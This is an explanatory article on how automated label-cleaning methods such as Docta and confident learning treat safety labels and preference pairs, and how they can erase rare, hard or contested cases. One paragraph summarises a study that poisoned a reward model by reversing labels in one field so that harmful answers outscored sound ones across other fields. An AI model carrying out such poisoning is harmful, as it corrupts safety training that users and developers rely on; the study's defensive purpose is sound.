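# Automated cleaning of alignment data and the loss of rare, hard and contested cases

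## Alignment data, its errors, and four kinds of unusual example

Alignment data are the labeled examples that developers use to train or test a language model's safe and helpful behavior. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, after which it simply continues whatever a user types. They then train it further to answer questions and to refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. Much of this later training depends on judgments by people, or by models standing in for people, about which texts are safe and which answers are good. Some of these judgments are wrong, and the datasets are usually too large to recheck by hand, so developers run programs that search for suspect labels and then change them or delete the examples. Most of these programs search for labels that look out of place, which can include correct ones.

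### Safety labels and preference pairs

A safety label applies to a single piece of text. Civil Comments, a widely used dataset, holds about two million public online comments. Its raters marked each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", a scale set out in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Developers use such labels to train a safety classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. Training adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A company can then use the classifier to screen what users type to a chat model or what the model answers.

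A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better, so the annotator only has to compare the two. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released safety labels on 265,000 question-and-answer pairs together with 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same question. They trained a moderation classifier on the safety labels and used the comparisons to train models that score answers.

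A model that learns to score responses from preference pairs is called a reward model. The usual recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, starts from a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives the chosen response the score *r*(chosen) and the other response the score *r*(rejected), then the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen one is

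P = σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training lowers the loss, −log P, across all the pairs. Suppose the reward model already scores a safe refusal two points above a harmful answer. If the label also favors the refusal, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, so this pair changes little. If the label is reversed, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient on the gap between the two scores is about seven times as large, in the opposite direction. A surprising label therefore changes the model more than an expected one. This larger effect is the reason to include an example whose surprising label is right, but it also makes a wrong label more harmful.

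Once the reward model is ready, developers use it to score the chat model's responses, then adjust the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes as now only one part of the training that follows the first stage. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. The labels matter just as much in this method.

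### What a wrong label teaches

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model may become harmful if it is trained on unsafe conversations that annotators marked as safe. In a preference pair, a wrong label raises the score of the worse response, and the chat model then learns to produce more responses like it. Some wrong labels come from careless clicks, and others from the forced choice between two responses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on medical answers, warns that a response can win a comparison because it is clear and confident, even when it is less accurate or less safe than the other.

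Developers can also go wrong by misreading a correct label. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a language model judged the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and classed 82.2% of the "chosen" responses as unsafe. The annotators had marked the safer of two responses, and often both were bad. Those labels may be perfectly accurate as comparisons, but they are close to useless as a guide to what a safe answer looks like.

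The damage wrong labels do depends heavily on where they fall. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a strong public reward model and trained it further on 1,000 preference pairs from a single field of advice, medical or financial, with every label reversed so that the harmful answer counted as better. They then tested it on seven other fields, including law, home safety and computer security. The original model never scored a harmful answer above a sound one in these tests, but the retrained model did so in 86% of pairs after the medical training and 97% after the financial training. Its overall score on a standard benchmark for reward models fell by only about five points, so a routine check might have missed the change. This was deliberate poisoning, and ordinary datasets have far fewer wrong labels.

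Random errors do much less harm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset at random and found that the resulting reward model picked the better response only 0.9 percentage points less often. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swaps among the pairs with the clearest winner left the reward model largely intact, while the same number of swaps among the closest calls nearly destroyed its ability to separate good responses from bad. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of harm. This also applies to the mistakes a cleaning program makes, which are not random.

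### Why developers automate the cleaning

The obvious remedy for a doubtful label is to ask more people. Jigsaw, the Google unit that ran the labeling for Civil Comments, showed each comment to up to ten annotators and some comments to more, according to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023). Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents per judgment, and Zhu and colleagues put the total at roughly two million dollars for 140 million judgments (two million comments, seven categories of label and ten judgments for each).

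That price is for quick judgments, and careful ones cost far more. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or about 20 minutes of labor per item across all four. At that rate, two million comments would take more than 650,000 hours.

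So developers first use a program to find suspect labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, call repeated human labeling "exorbitantly expensive" for large datasets. They had people review only the labels an algorithm flagged, which often cut the number needing human review by as much as 90%. Other developers also use models for most of the second stage. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, assembled 1.19 million examples for a safety classifier, had several models vote on the unlabeled ones, and then used further models to revise the labels. People supplied some of the labels and a small reference set for checking the votes, but they did not review each change.

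### Error, rare case, hard case, contested case

A label error is a label that its own annotator, or a careful expert, would withdraw on review. Zhu and colleagues found one in a public safety dataset. A user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, the assistant replies that this cannot be done legally, and the exchange is labeled "unsafe". Few people would defend that label on a second look. The annotator part of the definition follows Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who counted a label as an error when the person who gave it later rejected every reason they had offered for it. This rule is sensible but not foolproof, because annotators can end up defending labels they never gave. Wu showed 50 people the response they had just turned down, presented as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of the trials they did not notice. The definition therefore also allows for an outside expert.

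A rare case is a correctly labeled example of a kind that seldom occurs in the dataset. In a collection of household tips, for instance, one answer might advise pouring leftover pool chlorine from an old tub into a new one. An annotator who knows that some pool chemicals react violently with each other labels it unsafe. Nearly every other answer about storing and combining household supplies is harmless and labeled safe.

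Hard cases are also correctly labeled and may be common, but models or hurried annotators tend to get them wrong. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer process is safe, but a reader who stops at the word "kill" may label it unsafe. XSTest is a test built from harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and Kumar and colleagues use it to measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer.

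A contested case is one where competent people have reasons to disagree and no single label is the true one. For example, a commenter might greet a friend with a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Readers inside the community may see affection where outsiders see abuse. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) found such differences between groups of raters who judged the same comments from Civil Comments. Most safety datasets give such text one of two labels, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds a third, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force.

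The four kinds can overlap. A reclaimed slur may be rare as well as contested, and the warning about pool chlorine is hard for anyone who doesn't know chemistry.

### Why agreement does not separate them

Automated cleaning usually relies on a measure of agreement, such as neighborhood agreement (the share of the most similar examples that carry the same label) or model consensus (the agreement among several models on what the label should be). A low score does not record its cause, and the four examples can score low for different reasons. The exchange about hacking Amazon scores low because its label is wrong. The pool chlorine answer scores low because most of the examples similar to it are of a different, harmless kind. The question about the frozen process scores low because the models misread the same word as the hurried annotator. A "safe" label on the reclaimed slur will also score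 low if most of the raters come from outside the community.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* about measures taken during training, such as how late a network first classifies an example correctly. These measures tend to give similar scores to mislabeled examples, members of rare groups and inherently complex examples. Their experiments used images and film reviews, not alignment data, but the problem does not depend on the subject matter.

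In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) observe that "mislabeled" has no general definition. They ask what to do when an input has a 99% probability of belonging to one class and a 1% probability of belonging to another, but is labeled as the less likely one. For their own work, they count a label as wrong when its true probability falls below a chosen threshold. A valid but sufficiently unpopular label is an error under this rule, and they warn that the rule may not suit work concerned with underrepresented groups. They also note that when examples are few and their labels are mixed, the data alone may not show whether an unusual example is a mistake or a useful exception.

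### Flipping, removal and the two mistakes

After a program has marked a label as suspect, it can flip the label or remove the whole example, and *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) includes both in its definition of cleaning. Flipping replaces the label with the one the cleaning method selects. This changes a safety label from "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse, and in a preference pair it swaps the chosen and rejected responses.

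A cleaner can miss a real error, or it can remove or flip a label that was right. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, analyzed both mistakes for programs that delete suspect examples, and cautioned that an exception to a general rule can look exactly like a mislabeled example. The second mistake is worse, because a missed error leaves the dataset as it was, while a mistaken removal loses a good example and a mistaken flip replaces a correct label with a false one.

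These mistakes can go unnoticed when the overall result is good, as an invented example shows. A dataset has 10,000 binary safety labels, of which 500 are wrong, 200 are correct labels on rare cases, and 9,300 are correct labels on ordinary cases. A cleaner flips 400 of the wrong labels, 120 of the correct labels on rare cases, and 93 of those on ordinary cases.

| Labels | Number | Flipped | Wrong before | Wrong after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
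|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | 500 | 400 | 500 | 100 | 0% | 80% |
| Rare cases | 200 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 100% | 40% |
| Ordinary correct labels | 9,300 | 93 | 0 | 93 | 100% | 99% |
| All | 10,000 | 613 | 500 | 313 | 95% | 96.9% |

Overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96.9%, and about two-thirds of the flips are correct. But accuracy on the rare cases, which make up 2% of the dataset, falls from 100% to 40%, and they now account for 38% of the wrong labels. A model trained on these cases is likely to learn the opposite of what the annotators knew about them.

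If the cleaner had removed the same 613 examples, the headline figure would look even better, at 98.9%. None of the rare cases would have a false label, but only 80 of the 200 would remain for a model to learn from. Some developers openly accept this kind of loss. *SafeLens* (2026), which presents a system for screening video, acknowledges that its filtering may discard some correctly labeled samples and gives reducing overall noise as the main goal.

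Overall accuracy is a weak safeguard here because it rises whenever a cleaner fixes more labels than it corrupts. If the cleaner in the example had flipped the labels on all 200 rare cases, overall accuracy would still have risen to 96.1%.

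## Relabeling by the labels of similar examples

Docta is a free program that compares each label with the labels on similar texts and changes the ones that fit worst. It needs neither a list of correct labels nor a classifier trained on the data. Zhu and colleagues built it to clean safety data and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They ran it on eleven datasets. Seven come from Civil Comments, one for each of its labels, such as "toxicity" and "threat". The other four contain conversations with chat models: BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, from Peking University, and two collections from the AI company Anthropic.

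### The neighbor assumption

Docta first converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. The embeddings come from a public language model that was not trained on the safety labels, so wrong labels cannot distort them. Docta then finds each text's nearest neighbors, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

It then assumes that a text and its *k* nearest neighbors (*k*-NN) all have the same true label. This condition is called *k*-NN label clusterability. The condition applies to the true labels, which nobody can observe directly, rather than to the labels that annotators gave. If it holds, any disagreement among the annotators' labels in a neighborhood must come from a mistake.

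*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that the condition gets harder to meet as *k* grows, and therefore requires it only for the two nearest neighbors. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) loosened it further by allowing it to fail with some small probability. They attribute failures either to an embedding that places unlike texts side by side or to a text that has no single certain label. A better embedding can reduce the first kind of failure, but contested cases will break the condition under any embedding. *Beyond Images* (2022) warns that data with lower-quality features probably do not satisfy the condition well enough.

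### Estimating how often annotators err

This assumption lets Docta estimate the annotators' error rates without knowing any correct labels. It records them in a noise transition matrix, a table *T* whose entry *T*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that a text with true label *i* received the label *j*. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the table has two unknown error rates. Let *a* be the probability that annotators label a truly unsafe text "safe", *b* the probability that they label a truly safe text "unsafe", and *p* the share of texts that are truly unsafe.

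Docta groups each text with its two nearest neighbors and counts how often the different patterns of labels occur. If the three texts share a true label, and annotators err on each one independently, the counts should satisfy

P(a text is labeled "unsafe") = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

P(a text and one neighbor both are) = *p*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *p*)*b*²

P(all three are) = *p*(1 − *a*)³ + (1 − *p*)*b*³

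These three equations with three unknowns have one solution as long as labels are right more often than wrong. If the counts are 24%, 13.6% and 10.32%, then 20% of the texts are truly unsafe, annotators miss 20% of those, and they wrongly mark 10% of the safe texts as unsafe. Real counts never fit the equations perfectly, so Docta searches for the values that fit best.

The requirement that labeling errors be independent is a strong one, because many hurried annotators may misread the word "kill" in the same way and give a neighborhood of harmless computer questions the same wrong label. In the equations, this agreement counts as evidence that the labels are right, so the one annotator who carefully read the question about the frozen process appears to be wrong.

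### The score and the quota

Docta next scores each label. For a given text, let *ŷ* be the list of shares of its neighbors that carry each possible label. The score of label *j* is the cosine similarity between *ŷ* and a list with a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere, which simplifies to

Score(*ŷ*, *j*) = *ŷ*(*j*) / √(sum of the squared shares).

If 90% of the neighbors carry the same label as the text, the score is 0.99. If 30% do, it is 0.39, and if none do, it is 0. With only two labels, this score ranks examples in the same order as plain neighborhood agreement. The division can change the order when there are three or more labels. Zhu, Dong and Liu give an example in which one text's neighbors split 60/40 between two labels and another's split 34/33/33 among three. The label with 40% support scores 0.55, and the label with 34% support scores 0.59. The 34% label has a smaller share,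 but it should look less suspect because it is the most common label among its neighbors.

The program also has to decide how many low scores to act on. It sets a separate quota for each label, equal to the number of examples carrying that label multiplied by the estimated probability that the label is wrong. Bayes' rule supplies this probability from the quantities already estimated:

P(truly *j* | labeled *j*) = P(labeled *j* | truly *j*) × P(truly *j*) / P(labeled *j*).

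In the example above, the label "unsafe" is right with probability 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.24, or two-thirds. Out of 10,000 texts, 2,400 carry this label, so its quota is 800. The label "safe" is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.76, or about 95%, so its quota is 400 out of 7,600. The less common label therefore loses a much larger share of its texts. This is reasonable if the estimates are right, because safe texts are so numerous that even a low error rate among them produces many false "unsafe" labels.

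Docta then ranks the examples that share a label and flags the lowest-scoring ones until it fills the quota. It gives each flagged example the label most common among its neighbors. In a two-label dataset, this means flipping the label. According to Zhu, Dong and Liu, every wrong label must score lower than every correct one for this method to separate them perfectly.

### Correct labels among the wrong neighbors

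A rare case does not meet that condition. The pool chlorine answer is correctly labeled "unsafe", but the examples most similar to it are harmless household tips, so its label may score lower than many wrong labels.

The result of relabeling depends strongly on a text's neighbors. Suppose a program looks at 11 neighbors, and each has the same independent chance of carrying the correct label for the text. The number of neighbors with that label follows a binomial distribution, and a majority opposes the correct label when five or fewer carry it.

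| Share of nearby examples with the correct label | Chance that most of the 11 neighbors oppose it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.97% |
| 30% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.03% |

An ordinary text will almost certainly keep its correct label if 90% of the labels in its region match, and almost certainly lose it if only 30% do. Using more neighbors widens this gap. At 30%, the chance that most neighbors' labels don't match is 78% with three neighbors, 92% with 11 and more than 99% with 51. At 90%, it falls from about 3% with three neighbors to 0.03% with 11. A larger neighborhood reduces sampling error, but the error here comes from the mix of labels in the region, which a larger sample only measures more precisely.

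Under Docta's quota, a correct label with 30% support, which would lose a majority vote, can survive if enough real errors score lower and fill the quota first. The quota doesn't protect the most isolated correct labels, because a label that no neighbor shares scores zero and is among the first selected. If the quota equals the actual number of errors, each correct label selected leaves a wrong one in place.

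The quota may also be too large, because the estimate counts every disagreement among neighbors as an annotator's mistake. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 texts, all correctly labeled. One region contains 8,000 safe texts, and another contains 1,000 unsafe ones. The remaining 1,000 texts are tips about household chemicals, with 300 unsafe and 700 safe texts mixed at random. Counting labels in groups of three neighbors gives rates of 13%, 10.9% and 10.27%. The equations then put *a* at 5.6% and *b* at 1.7%, although both are zero.

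From these figures, Docta would calculate a quota of 148 flags for the label "unsafe" and 68 for "safe", and all 216 flags would be false. The 1,000 unsafe texts in the uniform region have perfect agreement, so all 148 flagged "unsafe" labels would come from the 300 in the mixed region. Docta would flag about half of the correct warnings about household chemicals, compared with a tenth of the safe labels in the same region.

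Concern about rare examples was one reason for comparing neighbors instead of using a trained model. Zhu, Dong and Liu argue that methods such as confident learning, which flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, can go wrong because a model may learn a common wrong label more easily than a rare correct one. Comparing neighbors avoids the training step, but both methods put rare correct labels at a disadvantage.

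### What Docta changed, and what improved

On average, Docta changed 6.16% of the labels in the eleven datasets. The share ranged from 2.22% for the label "obscene" in Civil Comments to 15.11% for Anthropic's data on harmlessness. In many of the published examples, the program corrected a plain error. In one, annotators had marked a conversation "harmless" although the assistant explained how to drug someone at a bar.

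To measure the benefit, Zhu and colleagues trained two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, as classifiers on the original labels and again on the cleaned ones. For Civil Comments, they reported F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the harmful comments and raises few false alarms. They tested each classifier on labels of the same kind it had trained on, original or cleaned, and on a "consensus" test set containing only the examples whose original and cleaned labels agree. The results for BERT on five of the seven labels were as follows.

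| Label | Same kind of labels: original | Same kind of labels: cleaned | Consensus: original | Consensus: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | 7.9 | 46.5 | 8.3 | 26.5 |
| Threat | 34.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| Identity attack | 49.8 | 69.3 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| Toxicity | 69.8 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Obscene | 53.2 | 50.9 | 54.4 | 55.5 |

The largest gains are on two infrequent labels, "severe toxicity" and "threat". GPT-2 shows the same pattern, with its consensus score rising from 2.4 to 17.6 on "severe toxicity" and from 31.3 to 49.0 on "threat". These results are evidence against the claim that cleaning always harms rare classes.

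The neighbor assumption helps explain these results. Threats are a small part of the dataset, but they resemble each other, so a threat that annotators missed can have other threats as its neighbors. Docta can then correct the label, which gives the classifier one more example of a scarce class. Most of its changes to toxicity labels also added to the smaller class. Non-toxic labels made up 86% of the originals, and in a random sample of 1,000 changes, 903 turned a non-toxic label into a toxic one. Docta can therefore improve the labels for a rare class overall and still remove the correct label from an isolated example in it. A single F1 score for all threats cannot show whether an unusual threat, such as one worded like friendly advice, lost its label.

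### What the human checks found

Zhu and colleagues had people check the changes in two ways, with very different results.

For the larger check, Zhu and colleagues had their in-house annotators review 2,000 comments from the toxicity data, half of which Docta had flagged. The annotators found 604 errors. Docta had flagged 415 of these, which Zhu and colleagues report as a hit rate of 69%. But by the annotators' judgment, flipping all 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected only 415 and made 585 wrong. Of those 585, 561 were non-toxic comments that Docta had marked as toxic.

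The hit rate is also specific to this sample, in which half the comments were flagged, compared with less than 5% in the full dataset. The annotators found errors in 189 of the 1,000 comments that Docta had not flagged. At that rate, Docta would miss about nine errors in the full dataset for every one it caught.

The smaller check used 200 examples each from the toxicity data, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. One person judged each example after reading verdicts and explanations from two versions of ChatGPT. Measured against that person's judgments, cleaning raised label accuracy from 91.0% to 95.3% for toxicity, from 89.3% to 95.9% for BeaverTails and from 91.5% to 96.6% for SafeRLHF.

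The two results for toxicity are hard to reconcile. Docta changed 4.82% of these labels, so a gain of more than four percentage points requires that well over 90% of the changes were right, but the in-house annotators judged 41.5% to be right. Different standards may partly explain the gap, since a reviewer who has just read ChatGPT's explanation may be inclined to accept it. The more favorable result is also based on only about ten changes, the number expected among 200 random comments. The 41.5% is based on 1,000 changes and deserves more weight, at least for toxicity. There is no check of that size for the conversation data.

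Zhu and colleagues also tested the classifiers against the reviewers' judgments. On the 2,000 comments from the larger check, BERT's F1 rose from 47.3 with the original training labels to 53.9 with the cleaned ones, and GPT-2's rose from 41.3 to 55.2. So the cleaned labels produced better classifiers even though the reviewers rejected most of the changes in the sample. One likely reason is that the changes led the classifiers to label more comments toxic, including toxic comments that the original annotators had missed.

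The same data are a good reason to use Docta to choose which comments people review. Annotators agreed with about 38% of its new toxic labels. If 3% of all comments are toxic but labeled non-toxic, as Zhu and colleagues suppose, then finding a given number of them by checking only Docta's suggestions would take about 90% less work than reading comments at random. A program can save reviewers a lot of time even if most of its flags are wrong, but changing every flagged label without review is much riskier.

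Some of the published corrections are doubtful. In one SafeRLHF conversation, a user asks how vaccines cause autism in children. The assistant answers that "Vaccines are associated with autism" and attributes the link to mercury and formaldehyde, then adds that no scientific evidence supports a causal link. The annotators had labeled the exchange "unsafe", and Docta changed the label to "safe". The original label is easy to defend because most of the answer is medical misinformation. The neighboring examples may well have been ordinary health questions with harmless answers, but Zhu and colleagues do not list them.

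### Measures that depend on agreement

Zhu and colleagues used the consensus test set because they wanted to compare both classifiers on the same examples and rule out bias from the cleaning itself. They also reasoned that a label is more credible when the annotator and the program agree on it.

But the rule removes every example that Docta changed. If Docta flips the correct label on the pool chlorine answer, the old and new labels differ and the answer drops out of the test. A classifier that has learned the false label loses no points for it. The test can therefore show whether cleaning helped or harmed the examples that Docta left alone, which are the great majority, but not how the classifier treats the ones it relabeled. In the other test, Docta cleaned the test labels as well as the training labels, so a classifier gains points for repeating Docta's mistakes.

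The consensus scores are the more cautious of the two and usually show smaller gains. On severe toxicity, BERT gains 39 points when each version is tested on the kind of labels it was trained on, and 18 on the consensus set. On the conversation data, the consensus gains are mostly one percentage point or less. BERT's accuracy rises from 91.6% to 92.1% on BeaverTails and from 90.2% to 91.3% on SafeRLHF.

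Zhu and colleagues also define a "credibility" score for a whole dataset. It measures how far the noise transition matrix is from a perfect one, in which every true label leads to the same observed label:

Credibility = 1 − ‖*T* − *I*‖ / √(2*K*).

Here *K* is the number of labels, *I* is the perfect matrix, and ‖*T* − *I*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *T* and *I*. For toxicity, the estimated error rates before cleaning were 22.7% and 29.7%, which gives a credibility of 73.6%. After cleaning, the credibility was 80.0%.

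This increase is weak evidence of better labels, because Docta estimates *T* from agreement among neighbors, and the cleaning makes neighbors agree. Flipping a correct but isolated label will normally raise the score, as flipping a wrong one does. The invented dataset with no errors would have a credibility of only 95.9%, and making some of its labels wrong would bring it closer to 100%.

Zhu and colleagues take the remaining gap below 100% as a sign that Docta is conservative and leaves doubtful labels unchanged. The gap could equally mean that many neighboring comments deserve different labels, in which case correct cleaning would not close it.

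### Errors created by splitting conversations

The two datasets with the highest share of changed labels are both from Anthropic. They are the harmlessness data (15.11%) and the red-team data (12.36%), which comes from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The average across all eleven datasets is 6.16%, but without these two it is about 4.5%. Zhu and colleagues had reshaped both datasets before cleaning them, which created some of the errors that Docta then found.

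The harmlessness data originally consisted of preference pairs. Zhu and colleagues split each pair into two separately labeled conversations, marking the less harmful one "harmless" and the other "harmful". But as with the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both conversations can be harmful, or both harmless. The split then gives one of them a false label, even though the annotators made no mistake.

Splitting also undermines the neighbor assumption. The two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the assistant's last reply, so their embeddings will tend to be close, but the split has given them opposite labels. In the matrix estimated before cleaning, a conversation had a 49.8% chance of being labeled "harmful" whether or not it was truly harmful, which would make the labels worthless. Zhu and colleagues recognize that the split is the main cause of this result.

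They also ran Docta on the original pairs, joining the two conversations into one text with a label for which was more harmful. It flagged only 5.4% of the pairs. A version of the language model Llama 2 trained on the cleaned pairs scored 72.2% on the consensus test, compared with 70.2% after training on the original ones. A neighbor's label is harder to interpret for pairs than for single texts. Two pairs about the same crime may lie close together because of their topic, even though the more harmful conversation comes first in one and second in the other. Zhu and colleagues also note that ranking two harmful conversations, or two safe ones, can be subjective. Some of the flagged pairs may therefore be contested cases.

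In the red-team data, each long conversation had one rating for harmfulness. Zhu and colleagues split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. In one exchange, a user asks for help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help the user needs. Docta changed the inherited label from "harmful" to "harmless". The change is sensible for that exchange alone, but the original label may still have been right for the full conversation, where the plan could have been dangerous.

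### Newer methods and rare cases

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, observe that simple neighbor checks wrongly flag correctly labeled examples near the boundary between classes. Their program, Relabeler, begins with the same check, then trains a classifier on a trusted set of examples whose labels agree with those of their neighbors. If the classifier predicts a flagged example's original label, the example returns to the trusted set. The program repeats this until no more examples return. It then chooses a new label for each remaining flagged example by combining the classifier's prediction with an estimate of how annotators tend to err.

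The tests compared Relabeler with Docta on images, news, headlines and computer code, with wrong labels added on purpose. Docta did well on some datasets. On clickbait headlines with 20% wrong labels, the version of Docta that ranks scores left 3.7% wrong. On computer code, also with 20% wrong, it left 38.9% wrong, nearly doubling the number of errors. A likely reason is that two almost identical pieces of code can need different labels because of one line. Relabeler left 19.9% of the labels wrong on the same code, barely fewer than before cleaning.

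The second chance should help a correct label near a boundary, where the classifier has enough trusted examples on both sides to learn from. It helps less with an isolated case, because the classifier trains only on examples that agree with their neighbors and may have no other warning about pool chemicals to learn from. Relabeler also learns what annotators' mistakes look like from the remaining suspects, and if these include correct labels on rare cases, it will treat such labels as typical mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues measure the share of changes that were right and the share of labels still wrong at the end, but these overall figures do not show what happened to rare cases.

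Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compare examples by the internal features of a trained network instead of a general embedding. They rely on the observation that a mislabeled example tends to resemble its true class more than any other. This is the neighbor assumption again, and it is least reliable for examples with few others like them.

Another option is to allow more than one label per example. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes a method that takes several candidate labels for a suspect example from its neighbors and gives each a weight. If one weight is high enough, the method keeps only that label. Otherwise it keeps the two strongest candidates and treats the example as uncertain. A correct label with 30% support would lose a majority vote, but it could remain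 as a candidate here. The method would still discard a label that no neighbor shares.

*LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting captions that do not match their images, may offer the most useful refinement for isolated examples. Its score starts with the distance between an image and its own caption, which does not depend on neighbors. It then adds how much the caption differs from the captions of similar images, and how much the image differs from the images of similar captions. Neighbors count for less the farther away they are, and also if their own captions seem not to match their images. An isolated example usually has only distant neighbors, so their disagreement should count against it less than under Docta's rule, which, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, counts each of the *k* neighbors.

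Zhang and colleagues also prove that a simpler version of the neighbor score, without these weights, does better than chance at separating wrong captions from right ones. The proof requires that, on average, some of a caption's neighbors are true paraphrases of it. A rare caption may have no such neighbors, and in their mathematical model its score then follows the same distribution as a wrong caption's, so the score can't distinguish the two. Their main results are again overall results, with the method beating other training-free methods on six of the eight datasets.

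One of the newer image methods, NeaR, was tested on classes of uneven size. *Efficient Vocabulary-Free Fine-Grained Visual Recognition in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses it to refine the labels a model has given to photographs of, for example, different pet breeds. Ten common classes had between four and ten training images each, and the other classes had three. NeaR beat an established method, CoOp, by 5.7 percentage points on average, but the imbalance was mild and the figure is not specific to the smaller classes. When every class had only one training image, NeaR performed poorly, which the paper attributes to "excessive label filtering".

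## Flagging labels that a trained model finds improbable

Docta checks each label against the labels on similar texts, while confident learning checks it against a trained model's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free program, cleanlab. The method works with any model that gives a probability for each possible label.

### Held-out probabilities and class thresholds

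The probabilities have to come from a model that did not train on the label being checked, because a model trained for long enough memorizes its labels, including the wrong ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained an image classifier on photographs of which 39% had wrong labels. By the end of training, its predictions differed from the given labels on only 0.6% of the photographs. Users of confident learning therefore split the dataset into, say, four parts, train a model on three and have it predict the labels in the fourth. They repeat this, holding out a different part each time, until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

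The program then sets a threshold for each label *j*, equal to the average probability that the model gives to *j* on the examples that carry it:

*t*(*j*) = average of *p*(*j*) over all examples labeled *j*.

An example counts as likely to be truly *j* if its *p*(*j*) reaches *t*(*j*). If an example reaches more than one threshold, the program picks the most probable label. If it reaches none, the program leaves it out of the count.

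Suppose a dataset has 9,000 texts labeled "safe" and 1,000 labeled "unsafe". The model gives "safe" an average probability of 92% on the first group and "unsafe" an average of 40% on the second, and these averages are the thresholds for the two labels. A text labeled "unsafe" that has a 95% probability of being safe passes the "safe" threshold, so its label is suspect. At 85%, it would pass neither threshold. A text labeled "safe" that has a 45% probability of being unsafe is also suspect, even though the model gives "safe" a slightly higher probability. Counting every text this way might give the following table.

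| Given label | Likely "safe" | Likely "unsafe" | Neither | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (9,000) | 7,800 | 200 | 1,000 | 225 |
| "Unsafe" (1,000) | 120 | 480 | 400 | 200 |

The last column is calculated by applying the error rate among the counted texts to the whole row. For "unsafe", 120 of the 600 counted texts are mismatches, or 20%, which gives 200 for the full row of 1,000.

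Northcutt and colleagues offer several rules for choosing suspects. The default rule flags the 320 texts in the two mismatched cells. Another uses the estimated errors as a quota, much as Docta does, and flags the 225 "safe" and 200 "unsafe" texts whose own labels have the lowest probability. A third ranks texts by the gap between the probability of the given label and that of the most probable alternative. The choice of rule matters most for doubtful cases. The default rule does not flag the "unsafe" text with an 85% probability of being safe, but the quota rule could easily flag it, because the 120 clear mismatches leave 80 places in the "unsafe" quota.

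### Infrequent classes and unusual cases

Models tend to give low probabilities to infrequent labels, and the separate thresholds correct for this. A program that flagged every label less probable than the alternative would flag any text labeled "unsafe" with more than a 50% probability of being safe, whereas the default rule requires 92% here. The low threshold for "unsafe" also makes it easier to find unsafe texts that annotators missed.

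But a threshold is an average over a whole class, so it does little to protect rare kinds of cases within that class. If the model has mostly seen harmless household tips, it may give the pool chlorine answer a 95% probability of being safe, and the program will flag the correct "unsafe" label. Unusual members of the common class are flagged even more easily. Suppose a worried parent asks how many tablets of a medicine would be dangerous for a toddler, and an annotator correctly labels the question "safe". A 45% probability of "unsafe" is enough to flag it, because the threshold that helps the program find missed unsafe texts also applies to this question. A few such questions among 9,000 safe texts barely affect the averages. A separate threshold for medical questions would help, but the dataset records only whether a text is safe, not its topic.

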